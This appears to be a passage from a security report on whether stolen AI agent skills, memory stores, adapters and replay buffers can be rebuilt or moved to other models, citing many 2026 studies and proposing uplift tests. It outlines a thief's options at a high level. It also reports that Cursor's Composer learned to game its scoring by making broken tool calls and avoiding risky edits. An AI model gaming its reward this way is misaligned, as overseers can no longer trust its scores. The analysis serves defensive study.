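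Agents seem to need outside feedback to improve the skills they write. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic skill writing, compared four methods and found that repeated revision improved skills when a teacher provided the criticism, but not when the agent judged its own work. All four methods fell well short of human authors.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, made feedback central to their method. They used a practice version and a held-out version of each SkillsBench task. Their system works through the following steps:

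1. Four agents attempt the practice version, each with a deliberately different strategy.
2. The system compares the attempts that passed with those that failed, and writes the difference into a skill.
3. A separate agent checks the skill for constants copied from the practice version and for instructions that a newcomer could not follow.
4. Four fresh agents attempt the practice version with the skill, and the system repairs whatever misled them or was missing.

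The finished skill then goes to agents working on the held-out version. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by making the instructions for improving skills a skill too (a "meta-skill"), which the agent also improves. Both groups tested their skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6, tested by Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna, tested by Tao and colleagues |
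|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without feedback | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| Refined by SkillEvolver | 56.9% | 54.5% |
| Refined by Skill∞ | – | 60.7% |

Each group found that its system produced better skills than people had. SkillEvolver's skills beat human-written ones by 13 points, but fell two points behind them after the change of model and harness. Tao and colleagues also tried Skill∞ with a second model, where it stayed ahead of the human-written skills by 5.3 points, and then with a second harness, where it stayed ahead by 3.6.

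The comparison somewhat favored the automatic skills. Each was developed through practice on a close variant of the task it would be tested on, while the rules of SkillsBench barred human authors from writing skills for any particular task. The averages also hide considerable variation between tasks. SkillEvolver's skills beat the human-written ones on 24 tasks, tied on 38 and lost on 21. Much of their advantage came from 23 tasks that no agent had solved with human-written skills or without skills. On those tasks, SkillEvolver's skills raised the success rate to 40%.

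For dangerous capabilities, the results by field matter more than the average. In the main test by Tao and colleagues, human skills remained ahead in natural science, finance and cybersecurity. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, agents passed 24 of 35 attempts with human skills and 18 with Skill∞, the same as with no skills. Human skills were also ahead with the second model, but Skill∞ led by one attempt with the second harness. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in cybersecurity, with human skills behind by 52.5% to 60.0% on eight tasks. However, their figures by field exclude tasks on which the system did not run, and the average of those figures is well above the system's overall score. The evidence on whether an agent can rebuild a security skill is therefore thin and contradictory.

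Where these methods work, cost is not much of an obstacle. SkillEvolver spent an average of $3.92 on each skill, or about $325 for all 83. For each skill, Skill∞ processed about 8.7 million input tokens, mostly repeated text, and wrote 66,000 tokens. The agent that improved each skill ran on the same model as the agent that used it, so a thief would not need a stronger model to rebuild a store. Spending more also seems to produce better skills. On some tasks where the method worked well, the success rate rose from 12.5% without a skill to 47.5% after one candidate revision and 82.5% when the system could try eight.

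The meta-skill, which is used to make other skills, might be a better target for theft than the other files. Improving it used about as many tokens as making eleven ordinary skills, and raised the average success rate of agents using the resulting skills from 55.9% to 60.7%. A thief could use it to make skills for tasks that its owner had never worked on.

The $3.92 figure excludes the cost of creating the practice tasks and the scripts that grade them. Both systems depend on these, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs works only where an automatic test can reliably judge success. Their instructions also let the improving agent read the tests and reference solutions for the practice tasks. SkillsBench had 142 contributors to write such material. A thief who wanted a store for a new purpose would have to produce the tasks and tests himself.

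How hard it is to recreate an agent's experience store probably depends on the kind of harm involved. A thief interested in network intrusion could simulate a typical company network, let agents attack it thousands of times and learn within minutes whether each attack had worked. For someone trying to make a dangerous substance, each attempt takes materials and perhaps weeks of laboratory work, and a failure may not reveal its cause. A store built from laboratory results would therefore be much harder to recreate than one built from simulated attacks. A store that records how one organisation's systems behave would also be much harder to recreate, because nobody without access to those systems could repeat the attempts. Defenders should worry most about stores that contain feedback that is hard to obtain.

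### A test on dangerous tasks

None of these benchmarks measures how much a store adds to an agent's ability to cause serious harm, and the seven security tasks are a poor substitute. The average gain of 16.6 points may not apply to such work. The gain might be higher, since skills help most with specialised procedures that models rarely see in training. It might be much lower if the hard part is judgement or manual skill that nobody can write down, as Patel's saxophone example suggests.

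A useful experiment would take a model that a thief could actually get, such as one with published weights, and give it contained stand-ins for dangerous tasks. For network intrusion, that could be an isolated copy of a company's systems. The model would attempt the same tasks in the same harness under four conditions:

- with no store
- with relevant public material, including published skills
- with a store that another team has rebuilt from scratch on a fixed budget
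- with the store that an experienced agent has accumulated

An agent with no store is too weak a baseline, because a real thief can at least use public material and try to rebuild the rest. In the notation used earlier, the value of the theft is

advantage from theft = C(m, h, u, stolen store) − C(m, h, u, store rebuilt for budget b)

where m, h and u are the thief's own model, harness and tools. The experimenters would repeat the measurement for several values of b, say a thousand dollars, a hundred thousand and ten million. If the advantage disappears at a thousand dollars, keeping the store secret achieves very little. If ten points remain at ten million, and the tasks really are dangerous, the store is proliferation-relevant by the definition given earlier and deserves protection comparable to that of the weights. Running the test again with each new generation of published models would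 show how long that protection is worth paying for.

Such a test would need many more than seven tasks. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 40% would require about 350 tasks per condition if each task ran once and the conditions used different tasks. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce that number. Some of the tasks should also be long operations, where small gains compound. The experimenters would have to secure the store they were testing, and could safely publish only aggregate scores.

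## Whether memory and skills work in another model

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built an early skill library by saving what it learned as executable code. Its developers gave the library to a different agent and reported that it helped. Code transfers easily because the game runs it the same way for every agent. But many of today's stores hold advice in plain language, which the receiving model has to find, understand and apply.

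A transplant means using one agent's store in an agent built on a different model. A thief who cannot get the original model has to attempt one, so the value of the theft depends largely on whether transplants work.

### Two models exchange memories

Tablan and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, testing a memory system that their company makes. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks in a simulated bank, then repeated the full set three more times. One agent ran on Mistral Large, a model with published weights, and the other on Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger closed model from Anthropic. Each memory store started empty and filled up as the agent worked.

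Without memory, Mistral Large passed 6.4% of its attempts. It passed 10.3% when it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 17.0% when it was also given the correct sequence of actions after every failure. These corrections raised Sonnet 5's pass rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. To save money, Tablan and colleagues did not test Sonnet with pass-or-fail feedback alone.

Verdicts mostly made Mistral more consistent on tasks it could already solve, while corrections let it solve new tasks, but less reliably. With verdicts alone, it solved 16 tasks at least once, only three more than without memory, but after passing a task it passed again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 61% without memory. With corrections, it solved 32 tasks but repeated a success only 65% of the time.

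Tablan and colleagues then froze the two stores built from corrections and gave each model the other's to read.

| Model | No memory | Own store, fourth round | The other model's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 49.5% | 31.4% |

The fourth round is the fairest comparison for a model's own store, because the store was still filling up during the earlier rounds. But that round is a single pass through 97 tasks, so those two figures are uncertain by eight to ten points either way. The gains from the borrowed stores are more precise, with 95% intervals of 16.0 to 28.9 points for Mistral and 1.8 to 11.9 for Sonnet.

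Retention, the borrower's uplift divided by the store owner's, was about 0.9 when Mistral used Sonnet's store and about 0.4 when Sonnet used Mistral's. Much of the difference comes from how many tasks the store's owner had solved that the borrower had not solved without memory. Sonnet solved 49 such tasks while building its store, whereas Mistral solved only 7. Each borrower succeeded in roughly 31% of attempts at those tasks, but Sonnet's figure is weak evidence because it comes from only seven tasks.

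### Answers or general skill

The borrowing models attempted the same 97 tasks that the stores came from. The rules written after failures repeat the correct tool names and values word for word, so each store resembles an answer sheet for the test, although the model still has to work out which answer applies to the current customer.

Tablan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They point out that the memory system never receives a task's hidden scenario, that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, and that each rule describes a situation an agent has to recognise. They also argue that the stores must hold general knowledge because a different model could use them. That last argument is weak, since a different model could also use stored answers to specific tasks.

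The first round is a better test of whether the rules contained general skill. When an agent reached the later tasks in that round, its store already held rules from most of the earlier ones. If those rules had contained much general skill, the agent should have done clearly better than one without memory. Mistral passed 9 tasks in that round with memory and 6 without, and Sonnet passed 26 and 22, differences that could easily be due to chance. Tablan and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain to the benchmark, in which success on each task tends to depend on a rule specific to that task.

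The results for individual tasks support the same conclusion. With Sonnet's store, Mistral passed nine tasks that it had never passed without memory and that Sonnet had never passed while building the store. Mistral passed one of them in all four attempts. Sonnet could not do these tasks even with its own notes, so Mistral's success presumably came from the correct answers that Sonnet had copied down.

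Even so, borrowers failed about two thirds of their attempts at tasks for which the store held a rule that had worked for its owner. To succeed, they also had to search at the right moment, tell the situation apart from similar ones and get through a long conversation without another mistake.

A store like this is most useful to a thief who will face the same cases with the same tools. Notes on one company's computer systems, for instance, might greatly help someone attack that company but be of little use elsewhere. Tablan and colleagues did not measure how well the rules work on unfamiliar kinds of task, so their experiment does not show how much a thief with new purposes would gain.

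### Memories from other tasks

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided the answer-sheet problem by drawing an agent's memories only from benchmarks other than the one it was attempting. The coding agents' tasks ranged from short programming puzzles to repairs in large software projects. At the start of each task, the harness retrieved three memories and added them to the agent's instructions. The table gives average success on three benchmarks.

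| Borrower | No memory | Another model's memories | Its own memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (from DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (from Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (from GPT-5-mini) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (from GPT-5-mini) | 41.3% |

Each transfer of memories from one model to another helped slightly on average. A model's own memories helped more than another model's in two of the three cases and equally in the third. All of these gains are small enough that repeating the experiment might change their order, and they are far smaller than the 22 points Mistral gained from Sonnet's answers.

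Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5 examine cases in which memories from other benchmarks had turned a failure into a success. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from reusing an algorithm or solution strategy. Most of it came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, keeping changes small, respecting the required output format and writing a quick test when none exists. This advice is the easiest part of a store to transfer because it applies almost everywhere. It may also be the part least worth protecting, since a competent programmer could write much of such general advice without stealing anything.

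The form of the memory also affected performance. With GPT-5-mini, average success on six benchmarks was 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with raw trajectories and 56.0% with short general insights. In one failure, the agent copied commands from an old trajectory even though they did not suit the new task. These results seem to conflict with those of Lei and colleagues, whose agents often did better with raw trajectories than with skills distilled from them. This is probably because their agents reused the trajectories on related but harder tasks, where the details still applied. If so, a thief would benefit more from raw trajectories when their purposes are close to the owner's, and more from general insights otherwise.

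### Borrowed stores that do harm

Memories from another model can also make an agent perform worse than having no memories at all. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B memories written from the work of a larger model in the same family, Qwen2.5-32B. Its average accuracy across four sets of maths and coding questions fell from 57.1% to 55.0%, while memories from its own work raised it to 59.8%. Most of the drop came from one set of short programming problems, where accuracy fell from 42.7% to 34.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on one maths set and rose slightly on the other two.

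Chang and colleagues think a memory mixes knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that produced it. To filter out those habits, they have several models attempt the same question and keep only rules that separate a preferred attempt, usually a correct one, from the others. Memories made this way raised the small model's average to 71.6%. But comparing several attempts by the small model alone raised it to 67.5%, so most of the improvement came from making comparisons and only about four points came from involving a second model. The models were old and small and answered self-contained questions, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

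*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing memory methods lowered the score of an agent using a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On the 301 test questions in GAIA, which call for research and tools, the agent scored 48.2% without memory. It scored between 41.9% and 47.5% with five existing methods that the researchers adapted so that agents could share experience. It scored 52.2% with the researchers' own system, which chooses experiences partly by how well other agents did after reading them.

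The agents within each of these tests appear to have run on the same model, so a change of model probably doesn't explain the poor results. Even without a change of model, shared experience can do harm because it comes from the wrong tasks or crowds the context. The evidence of harm is also weaker than it looks. The best of the five methods finished only two questions behind the agent without memory, and on a test of household tasks two of the five beat that agent by 3.6 points. In a separate check on 45 questions, Li, Bai and colleagues changed settings in ways that left the selected experiences the same, and accuracy still moved by as much as 11 points. Differences of a few points between memory methods may therefore be noise, and so may some of the new system's lead.

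A thief can test a stolen store on a few practice tasks and discard whatever makes his agent perform worse, provided he can tell whether the agent succeeded.

### Authors and users of skills

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested whether the strongest model writes the best skills. The tests covered five fields, including spreadsheets, software repair and web search. Each of six models attempted practice tasks, and an author model condensed the attempts into a skill. The model that had made the attempts then used the skill on new tasks. Five of the six also served as authors, which gave 150 combinations of author, user and field. The skills helped in three quarters of the combinations and did harm in the rest.

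A model's ability to write useful skills was separate from its ability to use them. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 was the best model without skills and gained the most from using them, 9.7 points on average, but it wrote the least useful skills. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most useful ones, though it gained the least from skills in SkillsBench. On household tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best skills but didn't benefit from using skills itself, because it already succeeded 87.6% of the time and had little room to improve.

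In all of these combinations, the skill came from the experience of the model that used it, even when another model wrote it up. Huang and colleagues also tested skills drawn from a different model's experience. GPT-5.4-mini wrote one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's attempts and another from those of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, and all six models tried both. The skill based on GPT-5.4's attempts improved every model, by between 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.5 points for Qwen3.5-35B. GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points from it, so retention (another model's gain divided by GPT-5.4's) ranged from about 0.2 to just over 1. The skill based on Qwen3.5-9B's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points and brought only modest gains for the other models.

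Qwen3.5-35B had gained only 5.5 points from a skill that the same author made from Qwen's own attempts. Another model's experience therefore helped Qwen more than its own did, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. Both results could hold if a model can usually use its own experience more easily, but a much stronger model's experience contains enough good procedure to make up for the poor fit. This explanation is a guess, because the comparison covers only two skills in a single field.

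### The skill execution gap

Lyu and colleagues made the clearest attempt to measure how much a strong agent's skills help a weak agent. They took 20 tasks from SkillsBench and made 30 variations of each. The weak agent used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model with published weights. It passed 21.13% of attempts without skills and 30.64% with them. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 80.44% with the same skills. The skills raised the weak agent's pass rate by about ten points but left it about fifty points behind GPT-5.5.

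That gap is large partly because Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that the strong agent could do and the weak agent could not do even with the skills, so the figure doesn't describe tasks in general. They also did not report how the strong agents perform without skills. Some of the fifty points must come from GPT-5.5 being the better model, and the experiment cannot separate this from a difference in following instructions. In SkillsBench as a whole, giving both models skills narrowed GPT-5.5's lead over GLM 5.1.

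To close the gap, Lyu and colleagues compared one successful run by the strong agent with the weak agent's failures on the same task, and had another model rewrite the skills to spell out what the weak agent had missed. They did not change the weak agent's model, harness or tools. The final test used the 29 variations of each task that were not used in the rewriting.

In the economics task, for example, a table of quarterly figures gives the year only in the first row for each year. The original skill includes an instruction to clean the data but does not mention the missing years. The strong agent carried the year down the column without being told to, while the weak agent matched figures to the wrong dates. The rewritten skill adds instructions to carry the year down and to check that every year has four quarters.

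Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four strong agents and two weak ones. The ranges below cover the four strong agents, which themselves passed between 69.6% and 80.4% of attempts.

| Weak agent's model | No skills | Strong agent's skills | Rewritten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 21.1% | 30.6% | 71.9% to 80.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.9% | 35.6% | 70.8% to 83.7% |

The rewritten skills recovered between 85% and 108% of the strong agent's score advantage over the weak agent without skills. In five of the eight pairings, the weak agent scored slightly higher than the strong agent. On average, the rewriting took one query to the strong agent, an hour and $6.32 in model fees per task family.

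GPT-5.6 Sol, which rewrote the skills, is a strong model, so it might have supplied the missing knowledge itself. To check, Lyu and colleagues used five tasks that Sol could not do reliably without skills. Sol passed 28.3% of attempts and the weak agent 7.0%. When Sol rewrote the skills using only the weak agent's failures, the weak agent reached 43.3%. Adding the strong agent's successful run raised this to 71.3%. Two other models did the rewriting about as well as Sol. So more than half of the improvement came without the strong agent's run, although the weak agent presumably started from the strong agent's skills in both cases.

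SkillOpt, which refines a skill document through repeated testing, worked less well. It brought the first weak agent to an average of 28.2%, slightly below its average with the original skills. According to Tablan and colleagues, SkillOpt's developers report that skills refined with one model keep some value for others. These findings can both be true, since 28.2% is still seven points higher than the agent's average with no skills.

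Skills rewritten for the Qwen agent also worked with another model and in another harness. On five task families, they gave Qwen a success rate of 79.1%. With the same files, Gemma reached 72.2% in the same harness and 83.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Instructions explicit enough for one weak agent can evidently serve another, so a store may need adapting only once.

This undermines the idea that securing strong models would also protect the stores. Someone with only the skill files faces the execution gap, but can close it easily with a record of the strong agent succeeding. Lyu and colleagues got that record by using the service as customers. A stolen trajectory would presumably work just as well, so a thief who takes both the skills and the logs would gain far more than one who takes only the skills.

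### What predicts a successful transplant

How well memory works in another model seems to depend mostly on how much the borrower's work overlaps with the owner's. In the bank, both agents had the same tools, documents and tasks, and the weaker model gained more than twenty points. When Kim and colleagues moved memories between different kinds of programming, the gains were one or two points. A store full of tool names and exact values is valuable where these still apply, but may mislead an agent elsewhere.

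The store also has to spell out what its owner does without thinking. Huang and colleagues found that the more useful skills tended to name specific ways of failing, give concrete remedies and list dangerous actions to avoid. Rewriting a skill as a checklist or as prose made no reliable difference. Good skills are also hard to recognize from their text. When GPT-5.4 had to choose the better of two skills by reading them, it was right 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the true difference was five points or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time, apparently because fluent, general advice looks better than it is. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% when it judged by those three features, though they had been derived from the same pairs of skills. More convincingly, the features improved new skills in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average.

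A model is well placed to benefit from another model's skills when it can carry out the instructions but doesn't already know what they contain. Mistral gained more than Sonnet from the exchange because it had more to learn. Qwen3.5-9B sometimes did worse with spreadsheet skills than without them, when the skills led it to try elaborate methods it could not carry out reliably. Neither a model's size nor its score without skills reliably predicted how much it would gain.

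How well a stolen store works depends as much on who runs the new agent as on the agent's model. In most of these experiments, the agent had to use the store unedited. A thief with practice tasks and an automatic test could delete misleading entries, fix tool names and rewrite whatever his agent failed to follow. The results with unedited stores are therefore a lower limit on how well the store would work for him.

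All of this evidence comes from office work, coding, customer service and similar tasks. It probably applies better to network intrusion, which an agent can also practise in simulation, than to physical work, where the agent may not carry out the steps itself.

### A test that separates answers from skill

No experiment so far shows both what a transplanted store contains and who could use it. The simulated bank experiment could show both with a few changes. The owner's agent would build its store from only some of the tasks. Other agents, running on several published models from weak to strong, would then borrow the store and attempt those tasks, new cases covered by the same rules, and new cases that need different rules.

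| Where the borrowed store helps | What it probably contains | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the tasks it came from | Answers | A thief facing the same cases |
| Also on new cases under the same rules | Reusable procedures | Anyone doing similar work with similar tools |
| Even on cases that need different rules | General working habits | Almost anyone, though such habits may be easy to find elsewhere |

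The experimenters would run every model, including the owner's, both without a store and with one the model had built itself. Lyu and colleagues left out the score of the owner's model without a store, which would show how much of the execution gap comes from the skills. Each borrower would also use the stolen store, first as it came and then after a fixed amount of testing and rewriting. The experimenters would repeat each condition several times to see which differences are larger than the noise.

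If stolen memories and skills work in another model without changes, a defender has to treat any leak as an immediate transfer of capability. If they work only after rewriting, the thief also needs a way to test the changes.

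## Experience held in updated weights and replay buffers

A thief can't edit what a model has learned in its weights the way they could edit a stolen skill file, so they can only use stolen weights unchanged or train them further. The replay buffer holds the logs the model learned from, which are mostly text, so someone else can train another model on them. A company whose model learns from its work therefore has to protect both the updated weights and the replay buffer.

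### From a log to new weights

Take the bank whose agent paid for a duplicate card charge out of the bank's own funds. To put the lesson into the weights instead of a memory store, the bank would go through six steps:

1. The harness logs each conversation in full, including every tool call. It may also log the probability that the model gave to each action it took.
2. A reviewer, an automatic test or another model scores the logs. Filing the dispute earns 1 and issuing the credit earns 0.
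3. The training program draws a batch of logs from the replay buffer, usually mixing recent logs with older ones.
4. It shifts the model's weights, or an adapter's, so that high-scoring actions become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The bank tests the new version on cases it kept out of training.
6. If the tests show no serious loss, the new version replaces the old one and starts to fill the buffer with its own logs.

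A common form of the fourth step is:

change in weights ∝ ρ × (score − average score) × ∇ log π(action | input)

π is the probability that the current model gives to the logged action, and the last factor is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The factor ρ corrects for the log coming from an older model. It is the current model's probability for the action divided by the older model's. If the older model filed a dispute in 20% of such situations and the current one does in 60%, disputes are three times rarer in the logs than in the current model's behaviour, so each logged dispute counts three times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how YouTube logs every recommendation with its probability, which makes this kind of correction possible.

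The correction works poorly for old logs of long tasks, because it multiplies the ratios from every step. With a ratio of 1.5 at each of ten steps, the trajectory gets a weight of about 58, so a single log can dominate the update.

Older logs are still worth including in training because new training can overwrite what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Large language models still have this problem, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying old examples as the main defence. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists two others: limiting changes to important weights and adding new capacity for new skills.

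### Products that learned from use in 2026

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes learning during a deployment from learning between deployments. Companies did both in 2026, though the distinction is less clear when they start a new deployment every few hours.

Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, periodically retrained a model for its customer-service agent. The agent handles missing food, refunds and late deliveries in seven places, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta set out to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in this agent with its own model. Keeta started from Gemma-4-31B-IT, a model with published weights, and first trained it on logs of the existing system. The new model then served some customers, and between late July and mid-October Keeta put six versions into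 service, each trained on failures of the one before.

An outside model inspects the conversations around the clock. For each confirmed failure, it determines whether the fault lay with the model, a tool, a skill or the harness. If it was the model, the system cuts the log at the first wrong decision and writes the smallest correction that the agent could have justified at that moment. In one example, the agent told a customer that the food was still being prepared, when the status tool had returned only "not picked up". The correction removes the unsupported claim but cannot add an order status that became available later. A candidate version must then do at least as well as the current one in simulation, be compared with it on real customers and get a person's approval.

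Cursor, which makes a programming tool, came much closer to live updating. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours for updating its Composer model. Daily Dose of DS, which publishes a course on the subject, dates the announcement to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, runs its tests and releases the result. The short cycle matters because the logs then come from the model being trained, or one close to it, so ρ stays close to one.

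In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the post does not give the number of cycles that produced them.

Scoring also went wrong in ways that a test before release might miss. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor corrected the scoring in both cases.

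Other companies sell tools for this. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that in November Microsoft added features to its Foundry platform that let experts rate an agent's logs and let customers run reinforcement learning on their own data. Datawizz (2026), a smaller vendor, announced a similar product in January. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but its five-hour cycle updates a shared model. None of these accounts describes a separate set of weights for each customer that changes as the customer works.

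### What a thief gets from each file

A weight fork runs without modification on suitable hardware. Its value to a thief is its improvement over the base model, which was already available. Keeta's last version completed 94.1% of 559 simulated cases, compared with 79.0% for the published Gemma model, so a thief would gain 15.1 percentage points on this one job. Similarly, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the published weights of Kimi K2.5, so a thief would gain Cursor's added training, some of which he might be able to do himself.

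*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights. They would fill about half a terabyte at four bits per weight and two terabytes at sixteen, so copying them at 100 megabits per second would take between 12 and 46 hours. A thief who already had Kimi K2.5, the model Composer 2.5 was forked from, would need only the differences between the two sets of weights. These might compress to much less, so size may protect a fork less than it protects an original model.

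An adapter is far smaller because it stores its change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix at rank 16, these measure 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% of the full matrix's 67,108,864. If a model had 500 such matrices and the adapter used two bytes per number, the file would be about 262 megabytes, which the same connection could carry in 21 seconds.

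| Stolen file | Rough size | What else the thief needs | What it does for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight fork | Up to terabytes | Hardware and a harness | Runs at once |
| Adapter | Megabytes | The exact base model, hardware and a harness | Runs at once on that base |
| Replay buffer | Megabytes to many gigabytes | A model, training skill and computing power | Nothing until he has trained on it |

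### Moving an adapter to another base model

An adapter responds to the internal signals of the model it was trained on. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that another model produces different signals from the same text, so the adapter's corrections no longer fit. Researchers have tried several ways to overcome this.

Trans-LoRA trains a fresh adapter for a new model, using the old model and its adapter as a teacher. The teacher generates practice data from a few examples, a filter removes any generated data that is unconvincing, and the new adapter learns from the rest. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-LoRA* that this method works across model families but takes about as long as training the original adapter.

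To avoid the training, Xia and colleagues find the main directions in the weight matrices of both models, line them up and project the adapter from one model to the other. The method needs no data and takes about 20 minutes on one small graphics processor. They tested it on four question-answering benchmarks, using Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with three billion weights or fewer.

The reported average improvement in accuracy over the base model was 0.848% for transferred adapters and 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the new model. However, the paper's sixteen individual results average 0.67% and 1.32%, so the transferred adapters kept about half the benefit. Two of the sixteen results account for four fifths of it. Direct training improved accuracy only slightly in most of these tests, so any ratio between the two gains is unstable.

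The most informative result is on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where training helped most. A directly trained adapter raised a Llama model from 56.6% to 60.9%, but the transferred one raised it only to 56.7%. On a set of science questions, an adapter transferred from a Qwen model raised the same Llama model from 68.4% to 70.7%, nearly matching direct training. Transfer without data can evidently work, but not reliably.

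Dinh and colleagues reuse an old adapter in a new model, with some further training. They run the same text through two related models, one for text and one that also handles images, each with seven billion weights. They then fit a linear map between the models' internal signals, which lets the old adapter use the new model's signals as input, and continue training on the new task. On most of the tasks they tried, this beat starting from a random adapter. Transfer is easier here because the models share a family and a very similar structure. *LoRA-X (2025)* transfers adapters without training, but its adapters need a special design from the start, and its examples only involve related image generators.

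All these methods for transplanting ordinary adapters use the original base model, either as a teacher or to line it up with the new model. If the base is public, a thief can download it and run the adapter there, so transplanting only helps him upgrade to a better model. If the base is secret and he hasn't stolen it too, he can't use these methods, so the adapter is of little use on its own, at least until someone finds a way to move it without the base.

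### Training a new model on another agent's logs

Replay buffers don't have this restriction. Researchers were studying how to reuse an older agent's work before language-model agents became common. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied how to start a new agent from an existing agent's learned behaviour when the two have different designs. They used Atari games, a simulated running figure and a simulator for steering high-altitude balloons.

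In a recent example with real customers, Keeta trained its own model on a filtered and edited selection of logs from a GPT-5.4 system. The share of simulated cases the model completed rose from 79.0% to 93.0%. GPT-5.4 completed 96.8%, so training on the logs closed 14.0 points of the 17.8-point gap, or 79% of it. Keeta had legitimate access to the logs, but a thief with the same logs and a similar published model could presumably have done much the same.

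Although the copy was competent, inspectors confirmed errors in 6.42% of its simulated conversations, compared with 5.59% for the untrained Gemma model and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues think that imitation taught the model to work through Keeta's procedures but not to avoid mistakes that arose from its own decisions. These mistakes appear only when the model acts on its own, and a thief would also have to find and correct them.

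A thief would also have trouble using the formula given earlier. Stolen logs come from someone else's model, so ρ may be far from one, and he cannot calculate it without the original probabilities. Jackson and colleagues say that even logs from older versions of their own model make training harder. Imitating the successful trajectories is simpler, and is roughly how Keeta began.

A small buffer of corrections is hard to train on, even for its owner. For their last update, Jiang and colleagues had 280 corrected decisions and tried three ways of using them. When they trained the model to imitate the corrected texts, it became so unstable that it made tool calls without stopping. When they trained it to prefer each correction to the original error, it started handing customers to human staff in its first reply and completed only 15.1% of cases. The third method worked. It uses two copies of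 the model, one of which generates a new answer while the other is given the diagnosis and the correction, and training moves the first copy's word-by-word probabilities towards the second's. The model then completed 94.1% of cases, and confirmed errors fell from 4.11% to 1.97%.

The corrections would fit in about 28 megabytes even at 100 kilobytes each. They are much more valuable per megabyte than a raw log, since reviewers have already found the failures, located the mistakes and checked the remedies. A thief could also turn the corrections into a written memory store instead of training a model on them. Nobody has reported how well that would work, or whether another model would make enough of the same mistakes for the corrections to help it.

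Datawizz advertises that customers can reuse their production data when a new base model arrives. The vendor gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a fork preserves one model's learning, while its buffer can also be used to train the next model. A company that guards its weights closely but leaves its training logs with a contractor may have given away the asset that stays useful longer.

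### Deployment as training

Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* forecasts that the best developer's lead will grow and that customers will find it hard to leave. Both forecasts depend on models learning mainly from use. Developers of such models would also want to release them sooner. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, so it would have lost four months of learning from customers if models learned mainly from use.

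Today a programmer can begin a project with one company's agent and finish it with another's. Patel compares switching away from a model that has learned on the job to replacing an experienced employee with a newcomer. He expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let models train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

Separate forks are expensive to run for small customers. Suppose a chip can do 600 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte of weights from memory. If each weight takes one byte and needs two operations per token, a chip serving a single user works at a 300th of its capacity. This simple estimate is consistent with Patel's figure of a penalty of more than a hundredfold. Serving many users together solves the problem, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. But in models like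 Composer 2.5, each token uses only about a 32nd of the weights, so the chip needs roughly 300 × 32, or nearly 10,000, simultaneous users to keep busy. Patel's estimate for another such model, DeepSeek V3, is over 2,400.

A large company's employees and agents might generate that much traffic, but a small firm's would not. Patel notes an exception: if the learning fits in adapters, many customers can share the base model, and most of the penalty disappears.

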